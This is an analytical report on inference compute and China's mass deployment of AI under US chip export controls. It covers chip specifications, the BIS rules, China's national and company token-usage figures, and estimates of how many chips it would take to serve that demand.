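# Inference Compute and Mass AI Deployment in China under US Export Controls

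## What is inference compute, and how do US export controls limit it?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of much of the equipment and memory that China would need to make such chips itself. AI companies use these chips mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, over a huge body of data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and inference compute is the chip capacity available for this. Most of the debate about the controls has been about training, and whether Chinese firms can still build models as good as the best American ones. But every question to a chatbot and every step of a software agent also takes chip time, so a service with hundreds of millions of users needs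 a great many chips.

### How a model answers a request

Models take in and produce data as tokens. A token is a unit of text, image or video data. In English text, it is typically a short word or a piece of a longer one. Providers measure and bill usage in tokens.

A model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the user's input. The whole input is available from the start, so the chip can work on all of its tokens in parallel, fetching each parameter from memory once and applying it to thousands of tokens. The chip therefore does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it fetches, and its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

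The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to fetch the parameters again for every token and does very little arithmetic with them each time. It spends most of its time waiting for data, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, limits the speed of decode.

The system stores intermediate results for each earlier token in a key-value (KV) cache so that it doesn't have to process those tokens again at every step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each conversation needs its own. The parameters and the cache are both stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. Its capacity limits how many users one chip can serve at once, and its bandwidth limits how fast they get their answers.

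### The H100 and the H20

Two chips from NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips, show how much the two kinds of speed can differ. The H100 dates from 2022, and US export controls bar its sale to Chinese buyers. The H20 is a cut-down version that NVIDIA designed for China to comply with the US limits of October 2023.

| | H100 | H20 | H20 relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | 990 | 148 | 15% |
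| Arithmetic at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Link to other chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 100% |

The H100 figures come from NVIDIA's specifications, except that the arithmetic speeds are half those advertised, because the advertised numbers assume a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. The H20's arithmetic and link speeds come from *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H20's memory figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024).

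A rough calculation from the table's figures shows that the H20 can generate text faster than the H100 for a single user but takes much longer to process a long document. With a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, the chip must fetch all 70 gigabytes for each token of the answer and perform about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The H100 needs 21 milliseconds for the fetching and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic, while the H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds and about half a millisecond. If fetching and arithmetic overlap, the H20 can generate at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48. Processing a 10,000-token document takes 1.4 quadrillion operations, which the H100 can perform in 0.7 seconds and the H20 in 4.7 seconds. Real systems are slower than this, but the contrast between the chips remains.

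Training resembles prefill in that it processes tokens in parallel, but on an enormous scale. Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025) write in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* that processing capability usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference. McGuire notes in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that training also needs high bandwidth, but inference is the only one of the two where bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic.

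The H20 was weak for training but good for inference. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, estimated that it was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. The Institute for Progress later repeated the figure but cited the same article, so it isn't independent evidence. The estimate also predates the H20's mass production. It nearly matches the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, which suggests that it holds only where bandwidth is the limit.

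Batching is the main reason for caution. Operators usually group requests so that one fetch of the parameters serves many users, and the arithmetic per fetch rises with the size of the group. In the example above, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. With short conversations and large groups, the H100 again outperforms the H20. Long conversations reduce this advantage, because each user's KV cache takes up memory and adds to the data that the chip must fetch. Khan and colleagues show this with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model the same size as the one in the example, whose parameters leave so little of the H100's memory free for the cache that the chip cannot serve large groups. The H20 was therefore a very good chip for chat with long histories, but a poor one for work that consists mostly of reading long new documents.

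### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first of the current chip rules on October 7, 2022. McGuire summarises it as a ban on chips at or above the level of NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020. Allen, a policy analyst, told the US House science committee in written testimony that the rule tested chips on total processing power and on interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters most when thousands of chips work on a single job, as in training. NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China for about seven months before the US blocked it.

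The rule of October 2023 closed that gap. In it the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the old tests with two new ones. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations, as it does on data sheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. The H100 can perform about 495 trillion steps per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits, it performs twice as many steps per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

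The second test is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. It stops buyers from getting round the first test by using more small chips. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The bureau will presumptively deny these licences. Sellers could ship a lower tier of chips after notifying the government. That tier starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

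The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, and TweakTown gives its density as 2.9. The chip fell 32 TPP below the threshold in one test for the lower tier and 0.3 below the density threshold in the other. Patel and colleagues observed at the time that NVIDIA had placed the chip right at the line.

In 2023 the bureau said openly that it wanted to catch chips that could train advanced models nearly as well as those already under control. It also mentioned the deployment of military AI among its concerns, and losing the H100 deprived Chinese firms of an excellent inference chip. But the rule set no limit on memory bandwidth or memory capacity, which matter most for decode.

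Analysts often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. An H20 equals 0.15 H100s by TPP but 1.2 by memory bandwidth. Any estimate of Chinese computing power that converts by TPP alone will therefore understate the capacity of the country's H20s to serve users.

### How the controls reached memory

The next large step targeted China's ability to make its own chips. In a rule effective on December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added controls on chipmaking equipment and certain HBM, and extended US jurisdiction over some goods made abroad. These limits apply to training and inference alike, since both need chips. The memory control also affects inference directly, and Epoch AI, a research group, considers the supply of HBM the binding near-term constraint on the output of Huawei, China's leading designer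 of AI chips. However, the Institute for Progress pointed out that the control covered HBM sold on its own but not HBM already packaged with a processor. NVIDIA could therefore keep selling H20s to China, each with 96 gigabytes of HBM.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement on certain advanced chips. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it had published no replacement by June 2026 (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

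According to NVIDIA's securities filing, the US government told the company on April 9, 2025 that it needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The rule therefore restricted chips by memory bandwidth, the quantity that matters for decode. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, and still did not give inference as a reason. NVIDIA (2025) took a charge of $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and left another $2.5 billion of orders unshipped that quarter.

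Shortly before, the Institute for Progress had urged the bureau to add memory bandwidth to its tests. It argued that inference played little part in building frontier models when the US wrote its controls, and that this had changed. Developers now run models to generate training data. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of many attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. The argument is sound, and it means that a chip that is good only at inference can still help developers build better models.

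By late July, the Trump administration had signalled that it might allow H20 sales again as part of a trade truce (Fortune, 2025), but by December it had approved only limited quantities, according to Khan and colleagues. By then, Beijing was also blocking imports of some American chips, including the H20. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic.

On December 8, 2025, the administration announced that it would go further and allow sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, sets the terms. For exports from the US to users in China, the bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The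 H200 is below both limits, with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and a bandwidth that NVIDIA lists at 4,800 gigabytes per second.

The rule also caps a seller's shipments of a given chip to China at 50% of its shipments of that chip to customers for use in the US. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that NVIDIA had sold around 2 million H200s in the US, which would put the cap at roughly 1 million. Actual shipments could be lower, because the bureau can refuse any application. Sellers must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test at least a sample of every shipment.

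This rule addresses inference more directly than any earlier one. It sets an explicit bandwidth threshold and requires buyers who rent out the chips to control their customers' access for both training and inference. It also loosens the controls by giving China access to chips that are strong at both.

These rules govern the chips that a Chinese firm can buy or make. According to McGuire, writing in December 2025, the controls still allowed remote access, which means Chinese firms could rent American chips in data centres through the cloud without owning them.

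### One stock of chips, two jobs

A firm must split its chips among several jobs, so using more for one leaves fewer for the others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that firms use a large stock of chips to train major models, try out new methods and serve customers, and that OpenAI spent most of its computing power in 2024 on research rather than on training or serving its public models.

A developer trains a given model only once, since the finished model can be copied, but the computation needed to serve it grows with every user and token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. So once a model has processed three times as many tokens in service as it did in training, serving it has taken about as much computation as training it.

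Chinese examples show how much the compute needed for training and for inference can differ. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. Allen warns that such figures leave out the hundreds of experiments before the final run, later fine-tuning and all inference. Even so, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered far more chips in early 2025, about 1.3 million H20s by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

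A country may therefore have enough chips to train good models but too few to serve them widely. It could also have enough chips like the H20 to serve models widely but too little processing power to train frontier models. Which is closer to China's position, and do the controls limit its use of AI as much as its training of frontier models?

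## How fast is China's use of AI tokens growing?

China's daily use of AI tokens grew more than a thousandfold between the start of 2024 and March 2026, by the count of the National Data Administration, the agency in charge of data policy. Its head, Liu Liehong, said that daily use rose from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives 100 trillion for the end of 2025 and 140 trillion for March 2026.

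### Two counts for June 2026

Two national figures for June 2026 differ by a factor of almost three. The administration's own figure is nearly 175 trillion tokens a day, or 125,000 per person in China, according to 华夏时报's *我国日均词元调用量激增至近175万亿你跟AI说的话都在烧钱* (2026), a post by the newspaper China Times. Three days later, TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put the daily figure for the same month above 500 trillion.

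The larger number, about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, also has official backing. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, published it in October and said it was nearly four times the December 2025 level, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written summary on the finance site JRJ. But CCID, another institute under the same ministry, was still using 175 trillion at the end of October, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026), from the technology site IT Home. 国家统计局 (2026), the National Bureau of Statistics, said in July only that daily use had reached several hundred trillion, which fits 500 trillion better than 175 trillion.

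The two counts apparently differ in scope. *激增1400倍的Token背后，中国大模型正在悄悄改变什么？* (2026), a set of charts from the news site Guancha (观察者网), describes 175 trillion as the core volume that officials monitor and 500 trillion as an estimate with wider industry boundaries. The article doesn't list what the wider count adds, but it might include companies' calls to their own models or systems they run on their own machines.

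| Date | Narrow count (trillion tokens a day) | Broad count (trillion tokens a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.1 | |
| Early 2025 | just over 1 | |
| End of June 2025 | over 30 | |
| December 2025 | 100 | about 125 |
| March 2026 | 140 | |
| June 2026 | nearly 175 | about 500 |

The broad figure for December, calculated backwards from the academy's growth rate, makes the gap harder to explain because it is only about a quarter above the narrow one. If the two counts differ only in scope, the use that only the broad count covers grew 13-fold in six months, from roughly 25 trillion tokens a day to 325 trillion, while use covered by both counts grew by 75%. Software agents running inside companies could perhaps explain that difference, but a change of method at one of the institutions seems at least as likely an explanation.

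Combining the narrow and broad counts gives a meaningless growth rate. Going from 140 trillion in March to 500 trillion in June would imply 3.6-fold growth in three months, or more than 160-fold at an annual rate. The narrow count rose by 25% over those three months, or about 2.4-fold at an annual rate. The broad count rose nearly fourfold in six months, or almost 16-fold at an annual rate. Chinese media do mix the two counts. *从1000亿到500万亿* (李, 2026), a China Youth Daily report from a supercomputing conference, compares the 100 billion of early 2024 with the 500 trillion of June 2026 and reports a 5,000-fold increase.

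The counts differ in trend as well as level. The narrow count is growing more slowly than before. It more than tripled in the second half of 2025, rose by 75% in the first half of 2026, and added slightly fewer tokens in the second quarter than in the first. The broad count was doubling about every three months. The difference in trend matters more than the difference in level for judging whether chip supply can keep up with demand.

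Newer official data are scarce. On November 17, state television's finance channel still gave 500 trillion tokens a day as the latest figure, according to *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) from the business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai). Jiangsu province's data bureau estimated that monthly use there had passed 450 trillion tokens by the end of October, according to *截至10月底江苏月度词元调用量超450万亿* from the technology site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). That is about 14.5 trillion a day and 30% more than a month earlier. One month in one province is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest a slowdown.

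Forecasts of average daily use in 2026 fall between the two June counts. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026) cites a report that forecasts 100 quadrillion tokens for the year, or about 274 trillion a day. The consultancy iiMedia's *2026年中国词元经济产业链全景分析报告* (2026) forecasts that annual use will rise from 24.6 quadrillion tokens in 2025 to about 112 quadrillion in 2026, or 306 trillion a day.

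### What the companies report

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, publishes its own count of the tokens its Doubao models use. Daily use was 120 billion tokens in May 2024. It had passed 120 trillion by April 2, 2026 and 180 trillion by June 23, according to 李 (2026) in the National Business Daily report *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*. According to TMTPOST's *Doubao Model Daily Token Usage Hits 180 Trillion* (2026), daily use grew more than tenfold in the past year.

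ByteDance alone reported more tokens than the National Data Administration's narrow count for the whole country. The narrow count probably excludes a large part of what ByteDance includes, such as traffic within its own apps. Timing could account for the difference of 5 trillion, since the national figure is an average for June and ByteDance may have used a later or busier day, but that would leave practically no AI use in China for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and other companies. Doubao's token use also grew by 50% between early April and June, twice the rise in the narrow count since March. Doubao's share of the broad count would be 36%, which is believable for one very large company.

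ByteDance has an interest in announcing a big number, and there is no common standard for comparing its token counts with other companies'. Even so, the narrow count is probably best treated as a lower bound on the volume Chinese services handle. It may still be a fair measure of growth in what it covers.

Ke Ruiwen, chairman of China Telecom, one of the three big state-owned carriers, said in December that its token use had exceeded 120 trillion in October, 15 times more than at the start of the year, according to 杨 (2026), in *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿*, also in the National Business Daily. That total is for the whole month and comes to about 3.9 trillion a day, or 2% of Doubao's daily volume in June.

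### What uses so many tokens

More people and firms are using AI, but the amount of work per request has changed far more. 观察者网 offers estimates for several tasks, which are best read as orders of magnitude:

| Task | Tokens | Equivalent in everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering an everyday question | about 1,000 | 1 |
| One in-depth task by an education agent | about 3.6 million | 3,600 |
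| A coding agent running for a day | up to 7 million | up to 7,000 |
| A 1.5-minute episode of an AI-made drama | 5–10 million | 5,000–10,000 |

At 1,000 tokens a question, the narrow count would equal 125 questions a day for every person in China. About 25 million coding agents running all day would use the same number of tokens. Guancha also cites a survey by China's internet registry in which 76% of respondents used AI to answer questions and 48% used it to make or edit images and video. Although answering questions is the most common use, it probably doesn't account for most of the tokens.

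Chinese sources most often attribute the growth in token use to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in many steps. One instruction to an agent can set off many calls to the model, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). At each step, the agent may look something up, run a tool and read the result before deciding what to do next. When ByteDance launched Doubao 2.1 Pro in June, it demonstrated more than 500 agents building a virtual city together, with over a thousand rounds of tool calls.

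Long contexts multiply the effect because the model receives the accumulated text again at every step. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, takes 50 steps, and adds 1,000 tokens to its context at each one, its input over the whole job totals about 2.2 million tokens. Three such jobs nearly reach the 7 million tokens in the coding agent's day. Short messages can use many tokens for the same reason. According to a National Business Daily headline from June 2026, a single "hello" used 50,000 tokens of a carrier's cheap AI package. An agent probably sent all its instructions and history along with the greeting.

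Reasoning models produce more output tokens because they write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these count as output even if the user never sees them. Video also adds tokens, since a model has to represent every stretch of footage as a large number of them, and a producer who rejects a clip pays for the next attempt as well.

Carriers now sell tokens to households much as they sell mobile data. China Telecom's monthly packages contain 10, 40 or 80 million tokens and cost between 9.9 and 49.9 yuan, according to the People's Daily (人民日报, 2026). The smallest package would cover 10,000 everyday questions, and the largest would last a busy coding agent about 11 days.

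### Why tokens are a poor measure of computing load

The token is mainly a commercial unit. In the NetEase (网易) article *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026), Liu Liehong calls it the "settlement unit" between technology supply and commercial demand. Tokens work well enough for billing because a provider can set different prices for different kinds. But a national total adds all kinds together, even though they place very different loads on the chips.

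Input that the system has already processed still uses memory but requires far less arithmetic than new text, and providers usually charge much less for it. In the example of the 50-step agent, only 69,000 of the 2.2 million input tokens are new. The system reuses stored results from the KV cache for the other 97% instead of computing them again. As agents spread, a count that includes cached tokens in full will therefore rise much faster than the load on hardware.

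Output tokens take more chip time than input tokens. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on an H20, generating an output token for a single user takes about 37 times as long as processing a new input token. Serving many users at once narrows the gap considerably, but a service that writes long answers will still need more chip time per token than one that mostly reads documents.

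Model size matters just as much, since a token from a model that uses 70 billion parameters takes ten times the arithmetic of one from a model that uses 7 billion. 金融界 reports that the academy's normalised average price was 13.46 yuan for Chinese models in 2026 and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones. Prices are only a rough guide to computing cost, because they also reflect profit margins and competition. By the People's Daily's rule of thumb, one Chinese character takes one or two tokens, so the same page of text could use twice as many tokens with one model as with another.

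Physical measures have grown much more slowly than tokens. China's AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 was 2.8 times that of a year earlier, according to a state planning agency statement carried by Webull. The narrow token count rose almost sixfold over the same period. More caching, smaller models, better software or busier chips could each explain part of the difference. *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), from the National Business Daily (每日经济新闻), reports that electricity use by internet data services rose by just over 40% in the year to date. That category includes much ordinary computing, so it is a weak check on AI alone, but it does show that data centres' power use is not simply proportional to tokens.

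The same caution applies to CCID's announcement that inference had exceeded training in data volume for the first time. If CCID means tokens, inference would have used only about a third as much computing power as training when the two volumes were equal, by the rule of thumb that a training token takes three times as much computation as an inference token. Any estimate of the chips China needs has to account for the mix of tokens as well as their number.

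### The OpenRouter rankings

News stories about Chinese models overtaking American ones often cite a different set of token counts, from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers around the world send requests to many companies' models through one account. 宋 (2026), in *23.45万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续十周领跑，包揽榜单前六*, gives 23.45 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 4.28 trillion for American ones in the week to July 5, 2026, and wrongly presents the platform's total of 46.7 trillion as global use. The Chinese figure comes to 3.35 trillion tokens a day, less than 2% of even the narrow national count for June.

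The rankings also sort models by the country of the company that made them, wherever the user is, so they don't measure Chinese demand. A programmer in Berlin who sends a request to a DeepSeek model adds to the Chinese total, even if a data centre outside China runs the model, while someone in Chengdu who chats in the Doubao app adds nothing. The country totals cover only the models on the platform's chart. Owl Alpha, an anonymous test version of a model from the delivery company Meituan, was fourth one week and missing the next, and its count stopped when it left the platform on July 1.

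By late November, weekly use of Chinese models had risen to 165.94 trillion tokens, against 13.94 trillion for American ones, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026). The article doesn't name the platform, but it calls this China's 31st weekly lead in a row, which fits OpenRouter, where the tenth came 21 weeks earlier. Use of Chinese models rose by 49% that week, while the overall total rose by 20%. The Chinese gain was larger in tokens than the overall gain, so part of it must have come from developers switching models or from Chinese models entering the chart.

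Token counts can be a misleading guide to spending. In September 2026, Chinese models accounted for 65% of the tokens on OpenRouter but only 30% of developers' spending, according to 观察者网. On average, developers paid more than four times as much per token for non-Chinese models.

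## How many chips would it take to serve this demand?

If each chip processed tokens as fast as DeepSeek's did in early 2025, serving China's token use in June 2026 would take about 400,000 chips by the narrow national count and about 1.2 million by the broad one. These are chips comparable to NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Either estimate could be several times too high or too low, mainly because the token counts don't separate different kinds of tokens.

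### DeepSeek's day in February 2025

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, a description of the company's inference system, covers the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025. In that time, the company's V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. For 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56%, the system reused stored results from earlier processing. The service ran on an average of 226.75 machines with eight H800s each, or 1,814 chips.

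The total of 776 billion tokens divided by 1,814 chips is about 428 million tokens per chip per day. Dividing the June 2026 counts by that rate gives:

| Tokens per day | What the figure covers | H800-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| 175 trillion | Narrow national count | 0.41 million |
| 180 trillion | ByteDance's Doubao models alone | 0.42 million |
| 500 trillion | Broad national count | 1.17 million |

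DeepSeek's rate doesn't seem to depend on anything unique to DeepSeek. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an outside team reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per machine on 96 H100s. Those are test results, and a real service with uneven traffic would be slower. If a national fleet ran at those speeds around the clock, serving the narrow count would take about 0.26 million chips.

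It is more useful to calculate input and output separately, because DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on different machines. DeepSeek reported that each prefill machine averaged 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached tokens, and each decode machine averaged 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's traffic needs about 95 machines for input and 131 for output. Added before rounding, they come to about 227, so the published figures agree with each other.

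*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper about one of Huawei's large AI systems, converts these speeds to 4,026 new input tokens or 1,850 output tokens per second per chip. Over a full day that is 348 million or 160 million, which gives a formula for any mix of tokens:

chips = new input tokens per day ÷ 348 million + output tokens per day ÷ 160 million

An output token therefore takes about 2.2 times as much chip time as a new input token. The formula assigns no chip time to cached input, although the chip still has to read it again during decode.

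### Why the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed

Counting arithmetic operations gives another check on the chip estimate. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, so each token takes about 74 billion operations.

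The chips did this work for 434 billion tokens that day, 266 billion of them new input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. That comes to 3.2 × 10²² operations, or about 205 trillion per second for each chip. The H800's peak is about 1,979 trillion per second at 8 bits, the precision DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, so the chips ran at about 10% of their peak.

The rule of two leaves out the computation needed to compare each token with earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion operations per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, which implies about 83 billion for inference. Using that figure raises the estimated share of peak speed only to 12%, though longer texts would raise it further. If chips ran at peak speed, 42,000 could handle the narrow count, about a tenth of the number implied by DeepSeek's real service.

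By the same arithmetic, the prefill chips reached about 15% of peak and the decode chips about 7%. Memory bandwidth is a major reason decode is so low. An H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) calculates that decode performs only about 11 operations per byte fetched when 16 H20s serve 64 simultaneous requests on a model like DeepSeek's. Prefill performs about 1,000.

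Batching raises the arithmetic per byte, but a mixture-of-experts model divides each batch among its experts, so each expert's share is harder to keep large. Each layer of V3 has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, so the average expert receives only one token in 32. DeepSeek therefore spread the decode of one group of requests over 144 chips, each holding two of these experts and a shared expert that every token uses. Each expert then gets enough tokens, but the chips have to send data to each other at every layer.

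Zhao and colleagues calculate that communication between chips on a 400-gigabit-per-second network takes 14.76 milliseconds per output token. Even if arithmetic took no time, this would limit each user to about 67 tokens a second. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second. With links of 900 gigabytes per second among 72 chips, the same method gives a theoretical limit of about 1,200 tokens a second per user.

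The rest is mostly time that chips spend waiting for one another, because one overloaded chip holds up all the others in its group. DeepSeek describes three mechanisms for spreading the load to prevent this. DeepSeek's test runs, which the Huawei paper also lists, reached 7,839 input and 2,325 output tokens per second per chip. The live service ran at about half the test speed in prefill and 80% in decode. Uneven traffic probably explains much of that difference, since the paper suggests that the prefill test balanced work between experts almost ideally.

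### How the answer moves with each assumption

The table changes one assumption at a time. The baseline is DeepSeek's day, with 56% of input coming from the cache, output making up 22% of all tokens, 37 billion active parameters, and about 20 tokens a second for each user. It excludes video and makes no allowance for peaks.

| Assumption changed | New value | Chips for 175 trillion tokens a day (millions) | Chips for 500 trillion tokens a day (millions) |
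|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.41 | 1.17 |
| Cached share of input | 35% | 0.49 | 1.41 |
| | 86% | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Output share of all tokens | 6.6% | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| All traffic like coding agents' | 96% cached, 0.3% output | 0.03–0.11 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Active parameters | 14 billion | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| | 72 billion | 0.80 | 2.27 |
| Speed for each user | at least 33 tokens a second | 0.65 | 1.84 |
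| | at least 67 tokens a second | 1.03 | 2.94 |
| Peak load against daily average | 1.23 times | 0.50 | 1.43 |
| | 1.5 times | 0.61 | 1.75 |
| Video | 10% of tokens, at 10 times the chip time | 0.78 | 2.22 |

**Cached input.** The low value comes from *Adaptive Context Parallelism for Production LLM Serving* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which reports a day of traffic on an Alibaba system where the cached share ranged from about 35% to 55%. The high value comes from *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which reports that 86.4% of the input came from the cache when a company ran coding agents on GLM, a Chinese model. Changing the cached share alone doesn't change the number of chips needed very much, because at DeepSeek's mix more than half of the chips are producing output.

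DeepSeek's 22% output share looks high for 2026. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of requests to April 2026 on a platform that hosts thousands of models, including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Kimi. The platform handled 35.8 trillion input tokens and 2.5 trillion output tokens, so output was 6.6% of the total. The median answer shrank during the year from a few hundred tokens to fewer than 100. The platform's customers aren't a sample of Chinese users, but low and shrinking output fits the spread of agents, which process many input tokens and generate few output tokens at each step.

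The number of chips needed also depends on the model's thinking settings. ByteDance's cloud business said in a statement reposted by datayuan (2025), *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿*, that customers turned on Doubao's deep-thinking mode in only 18% of use. A new low-thinking setting cut output tokens by 77.5% compared with the old single mode, and the company says quality did not fall.

**Coding agents.** *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using two American coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The sessions used 54.9 billion input tokens, 95.7% of them from the cache, and produced 0.187 billion output tokens. With that mix, the formula gives just 25,000 chips for the narrow count.

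That figure is too low, because the median step carried about 119,000 tokens of history, 24 times the average context in DeepSeek's service. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, so the chip would have to read 8.3 gigabytes for every output token. But even if generating output took 24 times as long as it does at DeepSeek, the total would be only about 110,000 chips. A trillion agent tokens may well need a quarter as many chips as a trillion chatbot tokens.

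**Model size.** The table scales the number of chips with active parameters. The two sizes come from the Alibaba cloud service described in *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). In one month, the service's 14-billion-parameter model received 767 million requests, its 72-billion-parameter model received 2.1 billion, and its 310-billion-parameter model received 240 million. A national average could therefore be above or below DeepSeek's 37 billion. The scaling is crude for models that use all their parameters for every token, because they have no traffic between experts and can run closer to peak speed.

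**Response speed.** To answer faster, a chip must process fewer requests at once, so it produces fewer tokens per second overall. On Huawei's system, each chip produced 1,943 tokens a second when the limit was 50 milliseconds per token, 974 when it was 30 milliseconds, and 538 when it was 15 milliseconds. The table applies those ratios to the output half of the formula.

Other hardware can lose even more throughput when it serves each user faster. In SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100*, an H100 produces 266 tokens a second in total when each user receives 42 tokens a second, but 73 when each receives 71, and 23 when each receives 100. A provider needs far fewer chips if users wait a little longer for each word, so one that is short of chips can slow its service before it has to turn anyone away.

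**Video.** The video row is only an illustration. 观察者网 estimates that a 90-second drama episode takes 5 to 10 million tokens, but this figure doesn't convert into chip time because many video generators refine a whole clip over dozens of passes instead of generating it token by token. Ten percent of the narrow count would equal 1.8 to 3.5 million such episodes a day, which seems high, although advertisements and short clips would also count. Even a small share of video could matter to the chip count if each token takes enough compute.

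### Why capacity has to match the peak

Demand varies over the day, but all the baseline figures assume that work arrives evenly around the clock. Xiang and colleagues found that requests to Alibaba's service peaked in the afternoon and fell sharply in the early morning, especially for code completion. Guo and colleagues studied an Alibaba trace in which the busiest period had more than three times as many requests as the quietest. If load swings evenly between one unit and three, the average is two and the peak is 1.5 times the average.

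A provider can't use idle chips at night to answer the next afternoon's requests in advance. If demand exceeds capacity by 10% for an hour, the backlog at the end of that hour equals six minutes of work for the whole fleet, and it keeps growing until demand falls to capacity. A batch of documents due the next morning can wait that long, but chatbot users expect an answer within seconds. Heavy load also slows responses before the backlog gets that long. Nixon and colleagues found that the wait for the first word rose sharply on heavily loaded machines, especially for requests with long inputs.

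Long inputs also make the peak harder to predict. In Guo and colleagues' trace, requests with more than 32,000 input tokens made up 4–8% of requests but 32–54% of input tokens. A few more people uploading long reports can noticeably raise the load with little change in the number of requests.

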